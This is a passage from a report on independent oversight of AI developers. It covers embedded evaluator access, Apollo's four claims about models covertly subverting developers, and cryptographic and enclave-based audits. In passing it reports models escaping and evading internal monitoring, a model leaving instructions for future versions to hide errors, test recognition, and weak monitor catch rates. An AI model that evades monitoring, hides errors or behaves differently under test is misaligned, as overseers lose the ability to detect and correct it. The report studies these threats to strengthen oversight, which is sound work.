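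OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says the company changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report. The researchers said their main conclusions stood. That is reassuring, but readers can't compare the drafts, and a change of emphasis can affect how seriously they take a finding that stays in the text.

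### Two pilot reviews of monitoring

METR had carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer four months before the breach. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR judged that one of them would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours.

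METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment of four companies. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but they did not approve the report itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

A second pilot ran at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices stayed in the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, both in the monitoring system and in the limits on what OpenAI's coding agents can do.

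OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had. They said they expected more transparency in future. Outsiders therefore know that the system had faults but can't judge how serious they were or whether the summary leaves out something important.

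OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the review. The version described in the summary was three months old when the summary appeared. The review is strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had faults in July, but much weaker evidence of whether it still had faults in the autumn.

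In both pilots, the evaluators found faults that the companies' own staff had missed. The results can't show how many faults the evaluators missed, because nobody had planted known ones for them to find. A company could measure this by adding a few harmless faults to a copy of the system and counting how many an embedded team reports.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues break the planning of an embedded assessment into seven questions, and recommend an answer to each as a starting point.

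| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can reach; model alignment, or whether models pursue the goals their developer intends | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work, and reasons for any refusal |
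| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does a review happen? | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after agreed events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
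| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |

The most demanding recommendation is that evaluators stay continuously. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but evaluators have to choose it before they understand the systems, as METR and Redwood discovered when two days became six. Monitoring and permissions also change constantly, so findings soon go out of date. A permanent team can check that a repair works and still works three months later, but it may grow friendly with the people it assesses. Rotating staff would reduce that risk but lose their knowledge of the company,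 so Charnock et al. also suggest that the team's off-site colleagues review the findings.

Where a permanent team is not yet possible, the timing of each visit matters. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Evaluators can instead agree on events that will trigger a review, such as a large jump in ability or the failure of a safeguard, but often only the developer can see that the event has happened. Unannounced visits would best show how the company normally works, but they are awkward to arrange because newcomers need vetting and managed devices before they can see anything.

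Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, while the dates and purpose of the review stayed public. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they want guarantees that developers cannot block publication. They are right, because a company with such a clause could host an assessment, suppress a bad result, and still tell customers that outsiders had conducted a review.

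The paper recommends that the developer publish its own response, listing which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the others. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings from METR's pilot, but METR's public account describes no formal way to escalate a problem that the company declined to fix. The paper proposes that evaluators eventually report the most serious unresolved problems to a government body, but concedes that companies may be less willing to volunteer for assessment if evaluators can do this.

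The risk of leaks to rivals is greater on site, where an evaluator may overhear conversations or notice things outside her assignment. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer have her use only company devices, log her activity, restrict what she takes away, and make her wait before joining a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, she might pose less risk than an employee, who can often move straight to a competing firm.

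Much of their case rests on examples from other industries. In the United States, nobody may slaughter an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present, the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and bank examiners keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. These examples show that a business can run with inspectors on the premises. They are weaker evidence that voluntary assessments will work, because those inspectors have a legal right to enter and report to an agency that can impose penalties, while an AI evaluator needs the developer's invitation. A developer that invites an evaluator in also takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

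### Anthropic's terms for METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

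Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Press accounts differ on customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA reports that these are off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as examples of what Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the redacted information can at least say whether it changes her conclusion.

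METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

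SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the first tier. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review. For now, the specialist examining the weapons claims works under the most restrictive terms. There is a case for restricting who can read records of weapons tests, but it does not explain why SecureBio needs permission to publish a conclusion, since Anthropic could protect hazardous details with redactions alone.

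The terms came out of a dispute over publication. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. By October 8, one of the two said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators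 may disclose whether it made major redactions.

On November 5, METR published a further assessment of Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI research. METR's ability to reject Anthropic's reading of its own threshold, and to publish that disagreement, shows some independence from the company.

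That review did not test the October terms, though, because its agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced for the embedded team. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing, which it could not do after the pilot at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

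OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

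Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but an auditor should not count it as an independent check on what OpenAI says about them.

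| Engagement | Outside staff | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One | Three weeks | Part of the live monitoring system | Anthropic approved which non-public details METR disclosed |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, breach investigation | A small team | Six days | Transcripts and messages, but no queries to the model | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public |
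| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot review | Two | July 21 to August 11 | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six | Ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

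The two later arrangements are much larger than the pilots and reflect different views of the evaluator's role. METR's team at Anthropic has general access and can investigate whatever it finds. Apollo assesses a fixed set of claims, which determine what it can access.

### Apollo's four claims

A company might promise that its models do not secretly work against it, and that it would notice if they did. Nobody could test that promise as worded, so Apollo has turned it into four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess the claims in two stages and publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. The middle column of the table gives the kind of evidence that would count against each claim.

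| Claim | What would count against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks that gave higher rewards for deceiving a grader or hiding an action | There may be too many tasks to inspect them all |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | A reproducible case in which a model subverts its instructions during a test | The model may recognise the test |
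| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records | Records may be incomplete, and attempts rare |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Cases in which a model subverts its instructions and its written reasoning gives no sign of it | Assessors have to create such cases in order to count them |

To assess the first claim, Apollo could draw training tasks at random and check what each one rewards. If it examined 300 and found none that rewarded subversion, it could be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of all the tasks did. In a set of 10,000 tasks, up to 100 could still reward subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will also get training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access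 would let it do better than random sampling. If signs of deception rise sharply between two checkpoints, Apollo can look at the tasks the model trained on in between.

Charnock and colleagues report that, in one case, a technical error led Anthropic to base rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic itself disclosed the error, and nobody outside the company could have found it by questioning the finished model.

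The second claim is the easiest to satisfy because it is about test results. It could be true of a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. "Strong" also needs a definition, and Apollo should say how much effort it would have taken to change its mind.

One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but it is hard to establish that there were none. Suppose a million records of internal use include ten attempts. An assessor who reads 3,000 records at random has a 3 per cent chance of seeing one. She would do better to start with records that the company's monitors have flagged, but then she relies on the monitors.

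So the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose Apollo thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion, and then finds no sign of it. If Apollo would detect 80 per cent of attempts, that probability falls to about 5 per cent. If it would detect only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that monitors catch 80 per cent of bad behaviour on average when they have access to a model's reasoning, and 52 per cent when they don't. That advantage would shrink if models learned to control what they write in their reasoning.

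The results also depend on how Apollo and OpenAI define subversion and which models they choose. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. The models that broke out in July evaded the company's monitoring. Under a broad definition, the first or third claim may already be false for those models, but both might pass under a narrow definition or for a different model. The reports will be easier to trust if Apollo settles the definition and the list of models before it looks at the evidence.

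The four claims are still much better than a general promise. Readers of the finished reports will be able to see which claim failed or which one Apollo could not assess, and Apollo has committed to listing the questions it couldn't answer. However, an assessor who spends four months on four claims may not notice a problem that none of them covers.

### Apollo's rules on interviews and redactions

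Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot freely publish what employees say. If, for example, an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in the spring, Apollo may look for logs that independently establish this and publish the information if it finds them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a company attestation and can publish if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

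There are reasons for such a rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or may be describing a system that another team has since replaced, and a company has a fair interest in correcting errors before publication. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, though the strength of that reason depends on how much detail the report may include. Readers would learn a great deal from "OpenAI declined to attest whether the monitor ran continuously in April" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

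OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

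Under these terms, OpenAI can't stop Apollo from publishing a critical conclusion, but it can remove much of the support for one. Readers would then have to decide whether to believe Apollo or the company. METR's terms at Anthropic are somewhat stronger, since the grounds for redaction are narrower and METR can argue in public that a particular redaction was unjustified. How broad the grounds are may matter more than a promise not to hide bad news. Almost any detail of how a company trains its models is commercially sensitive, so the company can redact it for that reason whether or not it is embarrassing.

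### Narrow scopes and small teams

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics say the November agreements offer less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning the pledge. He is still glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and he considers the partners credible.

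OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because querying the checkpoints of an unreleased model is deeper technical access than any outsider had during the July investigation, but still less than an employee has.

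Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have access to internal messages, such as those on Slack, because they can reveal how staff make decisions when they aren't writing for the record. They acknowledge that these channels also contain personal information and unrelated strategy, and that staff may move their conversations elsewhere if they know evaluators are reading. A company could partly address these concerns by opening only the channels where its safety teams discuss incidents.

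The restriction on interviews is more damaging. If 5 of 100 relevant employees know about a serious gap in a safeguard, an assessor who interviews 20 of the 100 at random has a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the 20, the chance depends on whom it picks. It is zero if all five work on a team that the company did not think relevant, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Von Arx makes the same point about interviews when she says that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

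Other critics doubt that six people are enough, even with good access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell replies that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents, and calls what such a team misses "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

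Krell is right about coverage but too pessimistic about sampling. Six people who each read 50 randomly chosen records a day for 60 working days will read 18,000. If they found no failures, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one record in 6,000 contained a failure they would recognise. The size of the company hardly affects that figure. But a small team can still miss a lot. In ten million records, a rate of one in 6,000 would allow more than 1,600 failures, and an assessor can't randomly sample meetings nobody recorded or systems she has never heard of. To find out about those meetings and systems, she needs time and colleagues who can tell her where to look.

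Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. The Indian Express cites experts who fear that, without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine. Reuters' sources say that the measures under discussion to prevent leaks include having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Barring simultaneous work would protect trade secrets with little harm to the assessment. Having employees watch would do more harm, because an employee with doubts about a safeguard is unlikely to raise them in front of a colleague.

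## Technical proof without revealing the model or the test

An evaluator inside a company has to see its secrets before she can vouch for anything. An outside evaluator usually has to reveal her questions, because she sends them through the company's interface, and the company could then train a later model on them. Cryptography and secure hardware could let the two sides run a test together without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator or her questions to the company. Third parties could then check the result without trusting either side.

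The method works only for claims that a computer can test, so it can help with ability and safeguards but not with internal process.

### Fingerprints, sealed machines and proofs

To make a cryptographic commitment to a model, a developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can feasibly build a different model that produces the same one. An evaluator can commit to her questions in the same way, so that she can't alter them undetected after seeing the score.

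A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As each layer of software loads, the chip takes its fingerprint, then signs the list of fingerprints. The signed list is called a remote attestation. An evaluator anywhere can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprints with those of the program she expects. To know what the fingerprints stand for, she needs the program's source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it.

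A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer supplies an answer and a proof that a model with the published fingerprint produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.

A short check can cover a long calculation, such as the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a language model's work. The developer first commits to the result it claims. The verifier then picks a random number z from p possible values, and the two sides evaluate two polynomials at z, one representing the true product and the other the claimed product. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so a false result passes with a probability of at most d/p. With d at one million and p at 2⁶⁴, that is about 1 in 18 trillion.

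### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a way to run safety benchmarks inside an enclave. An audit has six steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that covers both the image and the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it.
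3. The auditor makes the same check and uploads her encrypted questions and grading program.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system.
5. The grading program produces a single overall score.
6. The enclave signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model, questions and grading program to that score. It publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

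The researchers tried this on Amazon's enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic language. The enclaves had little memory and could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits.

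| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Sealing the machine slowed the model by only about 10 per cent but more than doubled the cost, because the enclave needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU was far more expensive. The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, but at the paper's prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

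At 1.84 tokens a second, generating a million tokens would take more than six days. The prototype was therefore practical for short questions but not for the long tasks that evaluators now give AI agents.

In an optional earlier step of the protocol, an enclave compresses a model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. A developer could then audit the copy and sell the original, which is risky for ability tests. The 16-bit model scored higher on MMLU, partly because it had not been compressed. A low score for the copy would be genuine but could understate what customers can get from the product.

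### Double Blind Evals

In 2024 OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran the first pilot of enclaves between an AI company, Anthropic, and a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Trask and colleagues, the pilot tested GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, on five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the parts worked together, but it had no valuable model or secret test to protect.

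Double Blind Evals, published in November 2026, protected both the model and the test. The evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google so that they could not end up in its training data. Google wanted to keep the evaluators from seeing the model's weights and the code that runs it. The model, a small commercial one called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

One set of prompts came from the private reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private set on content that is harmful in Singapore's local context.

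Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used or how the model scored, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. They also didn't measure the slowdown, and their figure of less than 5 per cent comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time.

Code review is difficult because each side must check that the other's program will not copy its secrets out of the enclave, and parts of that program may themselves be secret. OpenMined's software lets a company hide those parts if they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not rewrite Gemini's code to meet this condition within the project, so some of the code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.

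Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the cloud provider itself. The pilot is good evidence that a willing developer and evaluator can work this way, but weaker evidence that the set-up would stop a developer determined to read the prompts. Using a cloud run by a third company would strengthen that evidence.

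### A hidden test on a sealed model

Suppose a developer claims that its model would score below 20 per cent on difficult virology questions. An evaluator has 200 hazardous questions that no model has seen. She publishes a fingerprint of the questions and her grading program, and the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model. Both check the enclave's attestation and upload their files. The model answers 30 questions correctly. The enclave signs a statement that this model scored 15 per cent on this test, and then erases the weights, questions and answers.

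The developer can't train on the questions, and neither side can later dispute the score. Nobody has to read or store the model's answers, which could themselves be dangerous. For a test of weapons knowledge, keeping the answers hidden may be as valuable as keeping the weights secret.

| Question | Does the signed result settle it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model get this score on this test? | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Repeating the test on another maker's chips |
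| Does the test measure help with a weapon? | No | Expert review of the questions, and trials with people |
| Could the model have done better? | No | Stronger prompts, fine-tuning and a version without refusals |
| Did the developer test other versions and hide their scores? | No | A public log of every run that starts, including abandoned ones |
| Do customers get this model? | No | An attestation with each answer |

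Erasing the answers makes weak elicitation harder to detect, because a reader who sees only the score of 15 per cent can't tell whether the model was unable to answer the other questions or refused to. The two sides could agree beforehand that the enclave will also release the number of refusals and the score for each prompting method, but every extra number reveals a little more about the model or the questions.

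Hiding the questions stops the developer from preparing the model for those exact questions, but not from training it to do badly on virology in general. The model might also distinguish the test from ordinary use.

The log of runs matters because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. A developer that saw a test going badly could stop it and blame a technical fault. If the enclave publishes a notice before the first question, outsiders will at least know that a test began and never finished.

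### Proof that customers get the tested model

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol also checks that customers are served the audited model. Before serving customers, an enclave downloads the audit statement from the public log. When the developer loads a model, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the statement and shuts down if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signature that links it to the model, the customer's prompt and the audit score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could use the signature to show a regulator which audited model produced it.

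This would solve a problem that affects every earlier kind of test, which is that a developer can change a model without changing its name. Any change to the weights would produce a new fingerprint, so the old score would no longer apply. The system prompt and filters would need fingerprints too, since a developer could weaken the safeguards without changing the weights.

The most important ability tests don't fit this scheme well because they need a helpful-only model. That model often has different weights from the product because the developer has left out or reversed the refusal training. When the weights differ, the two models' fingerprints can't match, even if both have the same knowledge. The developer would have to prove that one model came from the other through a stated amount of refusal training. Schnabl and colleagues suggest their preparation step could be extended from compression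 to fine-tuning, but they did not build this.

Customers can't yet get such proof from the main providers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed May 2026 documentation for the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. None offered enclave attestations through its model interface or zero-knowledge proofs of its answers, and he found no provider that cryptographically signed evaluation results. Because the technology for enclave attestation already exists, he concludes that product decisions are holding it back, and he estimates that companies could adapt it within two to three years.

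### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that makes it. Researchers have found weaknesses in existing designs that let an attacker infer secrets from signs of the chip's activity, interfere with its memory, or disrupt the program while it runs. Ordinary software bugs inside the enclave can also undo the protection. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could forge a result that looked genuine.

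The party with physical control of the machine has the best chance of attacking it, which is another reason not to let the developer host its own audit. Chip makers fix many flaws with updates, although these can't protect secrets that have already leaked. Attestations include version numbers, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine with outdated software.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. A forger would then have to break every design to produce matching results. However, each enclave holds a copy of the weights and questions, so repeating the audit this way increases the risk of theft, because a thief would need to break only one.

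### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these weaknesses because a verifier doesn't have to trust the machine that produced the answer, but they have been too slow for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes this to several causes. AI chips are fast because they do approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single small fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), one system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total.

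*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model performs as claimed on text an auditor chooses, which is close to what a safety audit needs. Functions that go beyond adding and multiplying are especially slow to prove, because the prover has to show that each value appears in a table of correct ones. One such function, softmax, took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The proof for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token text took 131 seconds and covered only some of the model's operations.

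Proving times have fallen quickly. In November 2025, Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* reported that proving one matrix multiplication from DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, took nearly 57 hours on a workstation. A year later, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reported proving a 32-billion-parameter model's entire computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model of about 400 billion parameters.

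| System | Model | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Slow |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve, as reported by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | Texts of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the next token |

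The systems ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

Proving every answer a company sells still takes far too much computation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a proving time per GPU for FlashProve that is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-GPU system needs to read the same text.

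An audit, however, involves far fewer answers than a business does. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 answers of that length would cost about $32. For short question sets and medium-sized models, cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss the idea. Tests of the most capable models are harder, because their agents may work through a million tokens and part of the cost grows with the square of the text's length. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens.

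The proven model also differs slightly from the one customers use. Ordinary models round numbers during calculation, and the result can depend on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the behaviour of a copy that uses only whole numbers. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. On two standard benchmarks, copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Such a copy may be good enough for estimating a score, but a proof about it can't show that the model customers use gave a particular answer unless the company serves them the copy.

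Song proposes leaving the ordinary model unchanged and proving a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is false and the proof checks k random pieces, the chance of missing the fraud is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half the work every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would take about 6.6 times as many samples. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proof time has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds.

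Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along one path through the model. A full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the revealed values include some of the model's weights, so a developer would have to limit how many paths an auditor could request. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding about 1 per cent to a 13-billion-parameter model's running time. Auditors should ask how much of the calculation any such method checks and what it discloses.

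### What new chips could add

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys. The design would be open source so even rival governments could inspect it.

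The second processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work, and chips could combine their receipts to support a broader claim. This would let developers prove some things that a single sealed test cannot. A developer could show that a model's weights had only ever gone to a particular group of chips, which would be direct evidence that it had kept a commitment to protect the weights. It could also show that it had not secretly trained a larger model. If receipts accounted for 98 per cent of a data centre's capacity over a year, any hidden training run there would have to fit into the other 2 per cent.

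The chips could also enforce a promise. A developer might encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its misuse filters switched on. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not then run the model without the filters.

Petrie and colleagues expect a secure version to take several years, and think early versions would still need occasional physical inspections. They also acknowledge that whoever sets the chips' rules could abuse that power, but they consider this risk much smaller if the chips only verify claims and enforce nothing. Even a perfect chip couldn't detect every kind of misuse. For example, searching a company's software for flaws involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

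## Legal duties, whistleblowers and compelled disclosure

A developer can refuse to host an embedded team or run its model in an enclave. It has less choice when a law requires it to publish a document or answer a regulator's questions, and it cannot fully control what its employees tell outsiders. Officials see much more of the evidence these laws produce than the public does.

### What the laws require

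The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

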